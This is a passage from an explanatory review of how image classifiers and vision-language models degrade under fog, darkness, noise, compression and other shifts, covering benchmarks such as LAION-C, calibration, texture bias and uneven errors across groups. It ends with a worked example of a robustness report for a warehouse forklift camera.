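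The gap is more worrying in Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of breast cancer tissue in which a model has to decide whether an image contains tumour tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals in their training data ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital, where staining and equipment differed. A hospital that chose among these models by their clean scores could therefore have bought a useless one. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, and strong augmentation reduced it but did not remove it.

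Extra training data sometimes changes the relationship between a model's accuracy on familiar images and its accuracy on new ones. On photos from wildlife cameras in new places, models first trained on ImageNet showed a different relationship from models trained only on the wildlife photos. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater variety of viewpoints may have helped. On satellite images, which are all taken from directly above, the same extra training changed both accuracies but not the relationship between them. These results fit Taori and colleagues' finding that only larger and more varied training data helped on several natural test sets.

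Even a good linear fit between clean and shifted accuracy is little help in comparing models with similar clean accuracy. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 vision transformer designs. Within a size group, clean accuracy varied by only about 1.4 points on average, while accuracy under shifts varied by 3.8 points on average and by up to 11.85 on one test set. On ImageNet-C, the range widened as the corruptions got stronger. The design with the highest clean accuracy was often not the most robust.

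Larger designs had some advantage. The rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy under a shift was 0.36, so the larger of two designs did better about 68% of the time. Widening the network (using more numbers to represent each patch of the image) helped more than adding layers. All the designs in a size group shared one set of trained weights to save computing time, so the differences might change if each design had been trained separately.

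The problem extends beyond classifiers. *CrowdCC* tested 26 crowd-counting models and found that their accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict how well they did on degraded ones.

### LAION-C and the problem of familiarity

A high ImageNet-C score was impressive for a model trained only on clear ImageNet photos. Today's models train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, many of them grainy, blurred or heavily compressed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that these models may do well on ImageNet-C because their training data included its corruptions. It introduces six distortions designed to be rare even on the web and applies each, at five strengths, to ImageNet photos grouped into 16 broad classes, such as "dog" or "boat".

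The table shows the accuracy of a large vision transformer trained on two billion web images, before and after further training on the same six distortions. The further training was a check that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify them.

| Distortion | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
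| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as bent vertical strokes | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes neighbouring squares lighter and darker | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes pieces of other images onto it | 24.6% | 67.4% |
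| None | | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the distortions in LAION-C are less familiar to models than those in ImageNet-C. First, when they searched LAION, a large public collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions, they easily found similar pictures. Second, LAION-C was harder for the 58 models they tested. Many of the models' scores had reached a plateau on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but differed widely on LAION-C. Third, they measured each test set's distance from LAION by comparing the average and spread of the image embeddings. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

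The search is the most direct evidence that ImageNet-C is familiar, because the other two pieces of evidence also depend on how badly the distortions damage the pictures. LAION-C sets its top distortion strength so that either people or a standard vision transformer can only guess, so it would be hard even for a model trained on similar pictures. Glitch art and photo mosaics exist on the web, so these distortions are probably rare rather than completely new.

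The table also supports the objection by showing that training on the six distortions raised average accuracy on them from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on clean photos fell slightly. Familiarity with distortions can therefore add about 30 points, a gain that can't be seen in the clean score. The table doesn't show how much of any model's ImageNet-C score comes from familiarity. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the noisy and blurred web pictures.

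### Models against people

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a dark laboratory, in 11,400 trials overall. In each trial, a person saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The best model was far more accurate than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. The two were about equally accurate on the other three distortions, although people beat every model when the vertical lines were strongest.

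The best models did well on distortions that were probably rare in their training data, which is evidence that familiarity doesn't explain all recent progress. The researchers compared the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people separately for each distortion. A different model could be the best each time, so the result doesn't show that a typical model matches a typical person. Many models, especially older ones such as ResNets, did much worse than people on the mosaic, glitched and line pictures.

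The best models may also succeed by different means than people do. The overlap between people's and models' errors scored between 0 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means two observers err on exactly the same pictures. Li and colleagues suspect that some models use cues such as the background to identify a covered object, which works as long as objects appear in their usual surroundings. Someone checking a model's answers can't assume it will fail on the pictures that look difficult.

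### Why familiarity can be an advantage

A port that needs cameras to work in fog has no reason to care whether a model learned to handle fog from web photos or can handle unfamiliar conditions in general. For conditions that are common in web photos, a high score on a realistic corruption test is therefore useful evidence either way. The score still has the limits of any artificial test, and web photos of fog may look quite different from what a dirty camera on a crane records.

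LAION-C is more useful to someone who can't list in advance everything that might go wrong. No camera will produce its vertical lines, but a model that handles them without training on anything similar is more likely to handle other unexpected faults, such as a cracked lens or a faulty cable. However, a low LAION-C score is weak evidence that a model will fail in ordinary rain.

The two sides disagree mainly when someone uses an ImageNet-C score as evidence of general robustness. The score was already weak evidence for classifiers trained only on ImageNet, and it is even weaker for web-trained models.

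### Training on altered pictures

Developers can also familiarize a model with distortions by adding altered pictures to its training set. The gain is largest when the alterations match the test, as in the LAION-C experiment. The model there trained on all six distortions, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on five would have helped with the sixth.

Part of the gain can carry over to other conditions, but results on ImageNet-C-bar's new corruptions and on real blurry photos suggest that the gain shrinks. If developers can predict the conditions, they should therefore train on them. Otherwise, they should use varied alterations and expect a smaller benefit than the benchmark shows.

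Adding more augmentation doesn't always help, because methods can interfere with each other. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) generated artificial training pictures and repainted them in the style of other images. The repainting lowered the pictures' score on a standard measure of image quality, but they still worked well for training. They combined well with TrivialAugment, which makes one randomly chosen change to each picture, but not with some other methods. Designers would therefore have to test the combination they plan to use.

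### Compressing a model for a small device

Cameras, phones and robots often run a compressed copy of a model. Quantization, a common compression method, stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values within its group, so quantization rounds it to the nearest one.

*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) measured how this rounding affects models on clean and corrupted ImageNet photos. The table shows DeiT-small, a vision transformer whose file shrank from 84 to 26 megabytes. The severity-5 corruptions shown are among those where the loss was largest.

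| Test | Full precision | 4-bit | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photos | 79.9% | 78.9% | 0.9 |
| Contrast | 39.5% | 33.8% | 5.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.2% | 28.9% | 4.3 |
| Shot noise | 30.4% | 26.3% | 4.1 |
| Impulse noise | 32.8% | 28.9% | 3.9 |

A developer who tested only on clean photos would conclude that compression barely reduced accuracy. The loss grew with the severity of the image corruption, probably because small rounding errors don't change the answer on a clear picture, where the right class usually leads by a wide margin, but can change it on a noisy one, where the top classes are nearly tied.

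ResNet-50 lost almost no accuracy on either kind of photo, but its file shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, so the program had left most of the network unquantized. The result doesn't show that ResNet-50's design tolerates quantization.

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues then added a small correction to the compressed model's last layer and trained it on clean photos. The correction recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost on contrast but less than half a point on each kind of noise. For ResNet-50, it raised accuracy on impulse noise from 19.7% to 27.0%. The uncompressed model scored only 19.8%, so the correction must have done something other than repair the damage from rounding.

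Compression doesn't always reduce robustness. *CrowdCC* converted its 26 models to 8 bits, a milder compression, and robustness rose in some cases and fell in others. The error on clean images was lower than at full precision in 41 of 104 comparisons. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) describes an earlier study in which using fewer bits made networks less resistant to natural corruptions but more resistant to adversarial attacks.

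For VLMs, the evidence is limited. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) slightly blurred 100 pictures. A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 100 right answers to 97, while the full-precision version got 97 right both before and after blurring. Erol interprets this as evidence that quantization makes the model more sensitive to blur, but warns that the sample is small. However, both versions got the same number right on the blurred pictures. A simpler explanation for the 4-bit version's drop is that Erol had picked pictures it answered correctly when clear, so its score could not rise.

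With results this mixed, the safest course is to run the corruption tests on the exact compressed file that the device will use.

### Robustness lost during training

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared each layer's outputs for clean images and corrupted copies as a ResNet-18 trained. In the first layers, which detect edges and textures, the two sets of outputs were most similar early in training and became less similar as training continued. Augmentation methods such as AugMix made the later layers more robust but hardly changed the first ones.

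The researchers tried two remedies. One stops updating the first layers early in training while the rest of the network keeps learning. The other resets those layers to an earlier saved version partway through training and then updates them only slowly. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 39.2% with ordinary training, 42.5% with the first method and 43.1% with the second.

A developer who compared only clean accuracy could miss this benefit. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, freezing the first layers of MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, lowered clean accuracy from 84.6% to 84.2% but improved the mCE from 95.8 to 92.8. The improvement was smaller on ImageNet-C-bar, where the mCE fell from 94.4 to 93.9.

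Despite these results, ending the whole training run early would probably cause more mistakes on both clear and foggy pictures. Yang and colleagues observed the decline in the outputs of the first layers, not in the accuracy of the whole network. When Miller and colleagues tested networks after every pass through the training data, accuracy under several shifts, including artificial fog, kept the same linear relationship to clean accuracy.

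## In what ways do models fail on degraded images?

Accuracy in fog or darkness measures how many answers are wrong, but not whether the model was confident in those answers or whether the errors fall mainly on a few kinds of object or person. Anyone designing a system to handle a model's mistakes needs to know all of this.

### Confident errors

An image classifier attaches a probability to each answer, its confidence. Calibration is the match between that confidence and how often the model is right: of 100 answers given with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the answers into bins by confidence:

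ECE = Σ (n / N) · | accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin |, summed over the bins

where n is the number of answers in a bin and N the total. An invented classifier illustrates this with 1,000 photos in daylight and 1,000 at dusk.

| Light | Confidence | Photos | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 95% | 800 | 760 | 95% | 0 points |
| Daylight | 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 points |
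| Dusk | 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |
| Dusk | 60% | 500 | 200 | 40% | 20 points |

In daylight the ECE is zero. At dusk it is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 20 = 17.5 points. Average confidence falls from 88% to 77.5%, but accuracy falls much further, from 88% to 60%.

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues showed in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that real classifiers also become less well calibrated as the shift gets stronger. This happened with every method of estimating confidence they tested, and good calibration on clean images usually didn't carry over to shifted ones. Training adjusts a model's confidence only on the kinds of image in the training set. Developers often correct overconfidence afterwards by rescaling the model's scores to fit a set of clean images. That correction wouldn't change the invented classifier's scores at dusk, because the classifier is already perfectly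 calibrated in daylight.

VLMs can be badly calibrated even on clear pictures. Erol calculated a VLM's confidence from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that it gave to the n tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer:

confidence = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a confidence of about 0.999 throughout 2,000 questions about ordinary photos, but got only 55.6% of them right. All its answers fall in the top confidence bin, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.44. Strict marking may account for part of the gap, because "couch" counts as wrong when the answer key has "sofa". Asking a VLM to state its confidence in words may not help. Erol cites earlier work in which VLMs claimed nearly 100% confidence in objects that weren't in the picture.

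A model's confidence can be poorly calibrated and still be useful for deciding when to refuse or request a better photo, because that only requires confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the invented classifier answers only when its confidence is above 90%, it classifies half of the dusk photos and gets 80% of those right, compared with 60% if it classifies them all. The camera method Lens relies on the same property when it keeps the most confident answer from several exposures.

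Choosing the confidence threshold on clean images is dangerous because an engineer would then expect 5% of the accepted answers to be wrong, when at dusk 20% are. Testers can find a safe threshold by plotting, for each condition, the share of photos answered against the error rate among those answers. If a model's confidence is always 0.999, no threshold works, and the system needs a separate check on image quality.

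### Different answers to nearly the same question

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently 18 recent models answer simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, 316 of them with an image, in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants with different names, wording or picture layout but the same logic. Each model answered every question six times.

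The strictest score is the probability that a model gets all four questions right four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. For a question with c right answers out of six,

probability of four right = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c right answers. A single mistake in six cuts this from 100% to 5/15, or 33%. The score for the family is the product over its four questions. The table shows the five best models and, for comparison, Anthropic's best.

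| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, maths and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

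The top five models score 96% to 98% on one try but average 85.8% when every try has to succeed. Much of that difference arises because small chances of failure add up over repeated tries and questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's chance of answering a single question correctly four times is 93.8% on average. If its failures on the four questions in a family were independent, it would succeed on all of them 77% of the time (0.938⁴), which is close to its actual 80.5%. Failing one question in a family was therefore only a weak sign that a model would fail the other three. When one of the top 12 models made any mistake in a family, it usually made mistakes on just one of the four questions.

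These failures are only partly random. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed all six times. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and mostly succeeded on the rest, so two pictures that seem equally easy to a person can be very different in difficulty for models.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed in 84% of cases. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. This is probably because the model reasons about what its image-processing stage extracts, so if that stage merges two overlapping keys into one,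 more reasoning can't separate them.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for ordinary easy questions. On the original questions, individual volunteers were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on one try. No volunteer answered the same question repeatedly, so the strict score has no human equivalent.

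The results of this exam matter for tests with fog or blur because its pictures aren't degraded. If a model gives one answer to a clear picture and another to the foggy copy, the fog may not have caused the change. Testers can check by running the model on the clear pictures several times and counting how many answers change anyway. Only changes beyond that baseline are evidence that the fog did harm.

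### Reliance on texture and local detail

Some failures depend on which features of an object a model uses. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet-50, process small patches of the picture in their first layers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) used pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People nearly always answered by shape, according to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), while four classifiers tended to answer by texture and called the cat an elephant.

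*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* tested the classifier VGG-19 on 40 silhouettes, each covered with the surface of a different object. Its top label matched the shape for only five of them, and the correct shape ranked 209th on average among the possible labels. The model relied on shape more for rigid, man-made objects than for animals.

A model that depends on texture is vulnerable to degraded images because noise covers fine detail and blur erases it, while the outline of a large object survives both. In a slightly blurred photo of a cat, the model can no longer use the fur's texture, but a person can still see the cat's shape. The 2018 researchers also reported that making a network rely more on shape made it more robust.

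Newer networks still have this weakness. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He of New York University and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a report in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz. Some images became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture such as fur, or many small copies of the object packed together, which kept its details but destroyed the overall outline. Every network did worse than people on the silhouettes, and none matched the human pattern of results across all the conditions. The networks sometimes mistook altered pictures for crosswords, according to Spektrum's *Maschinelles Sehen*.

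Silhouettes may seem artificial, but a pedestrian in front of a low sun is close to being one.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, blames the architecture, arguing that a convolutional network that passes information only forwards, from picture to answer, will stay biased towards texture however much data it trains on. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, also calls the gap structural and says that the *iScience* study rules out a data problem, but then contradicts this by giving training on large image collections as the leading explanation. Tests of existing networks can show how common the weakness is, but they can't rule out that different training would remove it.

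Part of the dispute is about measurement. The usual score is

shape bias = answers by shape / (answers by shape + answers by texture)

Shape bias measures how often a network names the shape rather than the texture in pictures where the two conflict, but it ignores answers that name neither. A network that names the shape in 45 of 100 pictures and the texture in another 45 therefore has the same shape bias, 50%, as one that names each in only 10. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) replaces this ratio with an absolute score, based on whether a model recognises both objects in a pair of pictures made by arranging the same local textures differently. Across 86 models, this score also predicted robustness to noise.

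*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that shading, shadows and inner contours convey shape in addition to outlines, especially from unusual angles. To study these cues, the researchers rendered 120,000 images of objects with swapped textures from many viewpoints. If a model recognises outlines but fails in flat light, where the shading disappears, testers who use only silhouettes would miss the failure.

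### Errors that fall on some people and classes

Image degradation affects some groups of people more than others. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to photos of people, then compared what face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google found in each clean photo and its corrupted copies. Errors were generally more common for people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine, and for people photographed in dim light.

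Part of the difference for skin colour may come from how much light the face reflects. At the same exposure, a face that reflects a third as much light produces a third of the signal, and its image is about √3, or 1.7, times as grainy relative to that signal. Artificial noise added to that image hides more of the face. Reflected light doesn't explain the differences by age or gender presentation, which are more likely to come from the training photos.

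Suppose a detector misses 1% of faces in one group and 2% in another when the photos are clear, but 10% and 25% when they are noisy. The gap grows from one percentage point to 15, which neither a single average nor a comparison on clean photos would show. Testers therefore have to report errors for each group under each condition, along with the number of photos, since small groups can easily look different by chance.

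Accuracy can also collapse for most classes while holding up in a few. On the darkest images in *DarkQA*, LLaVA-OneVision answered "black" to most colour questions. The correct answer was a different colour for 85% of the questions, but the model named a colour other than black in only 12% of its answers, so it was right on at most 14% (12/85) of the questions about non-black objects. It might still have scored perfectly on the black ones.

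A table of accuracy for each class shows this directly, and so does a count of how often the model gives each answer, which requires no labels. If a camera's model suddenly reports "black" six times as often after sunset, something is wrong. Accuracy for each class is harder to measure on large benchmarks. ImageNet has only 50 validation photos per class, so at 50% accuracy the margin of error is about ±14 points, and testers may have to group similar classes.

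### Two problems at once

Bad conditions often occur together, as when a photo taken in dim light is both blurred and noisy, but most test suites apply one corruption at a time. In the LIBERO-Plus robot simulations, pairs of changes did more harm than they would if each caused failures independently.

Darkness and blur together can reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate drops, even if the two don't interact. *Accuracy on the Line* uses a probit scale, on which 50% accuracy is 0 and 97.7% is 2. Suppose darkness and blur each lower a model's position on this scale by 0.8. A model that starts at 97.7% accuracy would fall to about 88% with either problem alone and to about 66% with both. The combined drop is about 32 percentage points, while the separate drops add up to about 18.

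| | Strong model (z = 2) | Weak model (z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| Dark only, or blurred only | 88.5% | 21.2% |
| Dark and blurred | 65.5% | 5.5% |
| Sum of the two single drops | 18.5 points | 57.6 points |
| Joint drop | 32.2 points | 44.5 points |

On clear images, the strong model usually scores the right answer well above the alternatives. Darkness removes much of this margin but lowers accuracy only slightly, and adding blur then does far more damage than blur alone would. The weak model has less accuracy to lose, so its drop under both corruptions is smaller than the sum of its separate drops. A strong model with small drops in each test of a single corruption can therefore still fail badly when corruptions combine, as on a rainy night.

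The measurement requires four runs on the same pictures: clean, with each corruption alone, and with both. The order of the corruptions matters. In a camera, motion blurs the image before the sensor adds noise. A program that adds noise first and then blurs the picture removes much of that noise, since averaging nine neighbouring pixels cuts independent noise to a third. ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions form 105 pairs, or 2,625 combinations at five severities each, so it makes sense to test the pairs that the camera will produce.

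### Answers invented from context

A classifier outputs a label even when it can't recognize what is in the image. A VLM can be more misleading, because it can produce a fluent, specific answer that fits the question. It generates words that are probable given both the image and the text, so if the image contributes nothing, the answer depends on the text and the model's general knowledge.

Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, use a formula from information theory that makes this more exact. The information that picture and text together give about the right answer is

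total information = R + U(picture) + U(text) + S

R is information that both the image and the text contain, each U is information that only one of them contains, and S is information available only by combining the two. If the image is unreadable, only R + U(text) remains. That is enough to guess "red" when the question is "What colour is the light that the cars have stopped at?" It gives almost no information about the answer to "What colour is the car?", but the model can still answer "white" because many cars are white.

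Ryan and colleagues tried to make VLMs more robust by increasing R. Before training, the VLM generates captions for some of the training pictures, and the program adds them to the text so that it also contains information from the picture. This reduced visually induced errors by up to 38.3%. The method gives a model practice in using one source when the other is impaired, but a user who photographs a medicine bottle in the dark supplies no caption. If the question doesn't contain the missing information, the only good response is to say that the picture is unreadable.

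In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases they got wrong. In another 8%, the models answered a more familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues didn't count hedging in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether hedging is a useful warning that an answer is wrong.

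How a question is phrased affects whether a model invents an answer. On the darkest pictures in *DarkQA*, LLaVA-OneVision seldom reported objects that weren't there, but it often guessed "living room" when the question assumed there was an answer, such as "What room is this?" Erol found a similar difference on clear pictures. Some wrong answers to questions were plausible guesses that seemed unrelated to the picture, which he calls prior bias, but he found no such errors in captions. However, the language model that sorted these errors was given only the text, so it couldn't check them against the pictures.

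Wording alone can determine a model's answer. Erol asked two vision-language models (VLMs) whether an object they had already identified was absent from the picture, so the right answer was always no. SmolVLM2-500M, a very small VLM, answered yes every time on one of the two sets of photos, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 14% of the time.

Accuracy doesn't distinguish invented answers from misread pictures, and it counts lucky guesses as correct. A better test includes pictures so degraded that people can't answer the question, and treats "cannot tell" as the right response to them. It mixes these with readable pictures so that a model can't do well by always refusing. Testers can also ask the same questions with the pictures removed. If a model gives the same wrong answers with degraded pictures as with none, it is probably guessing from context.

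## What should a robustness report contain?

A robustness report should let its readers work out how often a particular vision system will fail in a particular place, and under which conditions. Suppose a warehouse wants a camera above its loading dock to stop an automated forklift whenever a person enters the loading area. Two suppliers offer models, A and B, that detect whether anyone is in a picture. On 10,000 clear photographs from a public benchmark, A is right 98.4% of the time and B 97.6%. If the warehouse had only these clean scores, it would buy A.

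### The place and the system

The report begins with the light, weather, distances and camera angles in which the system has to work, and how often each occurs. To measure this, the warehouse saves a picture every ten minutes while the forklift is running. It continues for a whole year because the sun shines straight into this lens only on winter mornings. An employee then sorts a random sample of 2,000 pictures by condition. The estimated share with fog is 2%, give or take 0.6 percentage points.

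The shares are needed to estimate how many people the system will miss overall. A small share doesn't justify leaving out a condition, because a forklift can injure someone just as badly in fog. A year of pictures can also lack conditions that will occur later, so a checklist is useful. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used one called CV-HAZOP, which lists 1,470 ways light, air, objects or the camera can disrupt computer vision. They kept the 954 entries that can be represented by changing a single image.

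The report should next give the model's version, the file that will run on the device, the input resolution and everything the software does to a picture before the model receives it. Resolution alone can determine the result. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away is 85 pixels high in the picture. If the software shrinks the picture to a third of its width and height, the person is 28 pixels high in the model's input. The International Organization for Standardization's draft standard on testing neural networks, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2025), recommends checking robustness again when developers adapt a network to new hardware, for example by lowering its numerical precision.

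The report also has to state the cut-off, which is the score at which the model reports a person. A detector with a low enough cut-off would miss nobody, but it would also stop the forklift for shadows. The report therefore has to give missed people and false alarms at the same cut-off.

### The altered pictures

The warehouse can photograph people at its dock at dusk, in rain and in low sun. Fog is too rare to photograph, so the testers generate it from depth measurements, with the fog's thickness β set to 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 per metre. At these settings, the camera receives 64%, 41% and 17% of the light from a person 15 metres away.

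Readers can interpret and reproduce those numbers, but not "fog, severity 3". Becker and colleagues compare two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at severities 1 to 5. One follows ImageNet-C and the other comes from research on image quality, and the same severity number produces different amounts of blur. They suggest measuring how much each setting changes the pictures. One of their three measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

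PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 1 / MSE )

where MSE is the average squared change in a pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10 has an MSE of about 0.01, so its PSNR is about 20 decibels. A lower PSNR means a larger change. The number describes the distortion and, as Becker and colleagues point out, doesn't predict how difficult a picture will be for a model.

For random effects, the report should include the seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random numbers. *VLM-RobustBench* fixes a seed for each picture, so each picture gets the same noise in every run. Example images at each strength are just as important, because they show mistakes that can be hard to spot in a list of settings. An example of *VLM-RobustBench*'s sixfold enlargement would show whether the program had cropped away most of the scene.

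The suppliers also have to disclose whether they trained on the alterations used in the test. In this example, supplier B trained its model with the same fog program, so its fog result may still be useful but is weaker evidence than its result in low sun, which no one simulated.

### Can people still see the person?

Testers need to decide how much an image can be altered before a wrong answer stops counting against the model. Hu and colleagues base this limit on human performance, so a change that doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect the model's either.

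They measure the size of a change by

visual change = 1 − VIF

where VIF, visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original picture's visible information survives. The visual change counts as 0 if people can't notice the alteration or if it improves the picture. Using this scale instead of a program's own settings makes sense because the same setting can have opposite effects. Brightening a dark photo makes the objects in it easier to see, and brightening a pale one makes them harder to see.

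About 2,000 people recruited through an online work platform saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose between "car" and "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each of eight alterations, five people judged each of 1,000 altered pictures and their originals. The researchers sorted the pictures by amount of visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. The table gives two limits, one for accuracy and one for giving the same answer as on the original.

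| Alteration | Limit for accuracy | Limit for the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Random colour changes | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People tolerated a lot of blur but much less change in colour. When contrast was altered, their answers began to change at 0.28, but their accuracy held up to 0.77. This can happen if about as many answers became right as became wrong. The limits are rough, and the one for brightness is 0.8 in the paper's text but 0.87 in its table. They also apply only to similar pictures. On the tiny photos of CIFAR-10, for example, the limit for frost was 0.61.

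Viewing time matters too. People recognise rotated objects much better with unlimited time than in a glance, so a limit based on 200-millisecond viewing may leave out pictures that a person could recognise in two seconds. The dock's testers give 30 employees half a second per picture, about as long as a driver might glance at a mirror. They find the person in 99% of the clear pictures and 98% of those with the densest of the three fogs. At β = 0.24, where only 3% of the light arrives, they find the person in 81%. The testers therefore use β = 0.12 as the strongest fog when comparing A and B.

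The limit of human vision is a fair basis for comparing models, but meeting it doesn't make the dock safe, because a forklift can still hit a person whom nobody can see in thick fog. Beyond that limit, the warehouse needs another safeguard, such as a different sensor or a rule that the forklift stops.

### Setting the pass mark before the test

Hu and colleagues require a model's accuracy on altered pictures within the human limit to be at least as high as on the originals, with 95% confidence. They tested ResNet-50 on recognising cars in noisy pictures. Its accuracy fell by 0.45 points, with a standard error of 0.61. The upper end of the one-sided interval was

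0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45 points

ResNet-50 failed because this is above zero, but the result is also compatible with no drop. Under this rule, a model whose true drop is zero would fail about 95% of the time, since it would pass only if chance made it look clearly better on the noisy pictures than on the clean ones. A workable rule has to allow some loss. With a tolerance of two points, ResNet-50 would have passed.

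In its draft, ISO asks testers to set a threshold for the drop in performance in advance and justify it. But even a poor model can have a small drop, so the dock needs a limit on the misses themselves.

The warehouse has a laser scanner on the forklift as a second safeguard. It requires the upper end of the model's 95% interval to be no higher than 5% for missed people and 3% for false alarms in every condition. This allows up to 36 misses in 1,000 pictures of people but only three in 200, so a supplier with a good model benefits from a larger test.

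The warehouse writes down and dates the rule and the list of conditions before anyone runs a model. Otherwise a supplier who fails in low sun could argue afterwards that 10% is acceptable, or that low sun was never one of the operating conditions.

### The results at the dock

Each model receives the same 1,000 pictures of people in each condition. Rain at night is a separate condition because the effects of rain and darkness can add up, and ISO's draft requires tests of single conditions and meaningful combinations. The table gives the share of people each model missed, with 95% intervals in brackets.

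| Condition | Share of working time | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 55% | 0.6% (0.2–1.3) | 0.9% (0.4–1.7) |
| Dusk or dawn | 10% | 1.0% (0.5–1.8) | 1.2% (0.6–2.1) |
| Dry night, lamps on | 18% | 1.8% (1.1–2.8) | 1.7% (1.0–2.7) |
| Rain by day | 5% | 1.6% (0.9–2.6) | 1.8% (1.1–2.8) |
| Rain at night | 4% | 2.5% (1.6–3.7) | 2.8% (1.9–4.0) |
| Low sun in the lens | 5% | 8.4% (6.8–10.3) | 3.3% (2.3–4.6) |
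| Fog, β = 0.12 | 2% | 3.1% (2.1–4.4) | 2.7% (1.8–3.9) |
| Camera knocked 10° sideways | 1% | 2.3% (1.5–3.4) | 2.5% (1.6–3.7) |

Both models meet the limit for false alarms in all eight conditions. Model A scored higher on clean images but fails in low sun, while model B passes in every condition.

Weighted by working time, A misses 1.44% of people and B misses 1.37%, so their averages are nearly the same. At a dock with more clear daylight, where the sun reached the lens only 2% of the time, A would miss slightly fewer people overall than B (1.2% against 1.3%) but still fail the rule. The warehouse might then prefer to buy A, fit a sunshade and repeat the low-sun test. It can consider this only because the report gives results for each condition separately.

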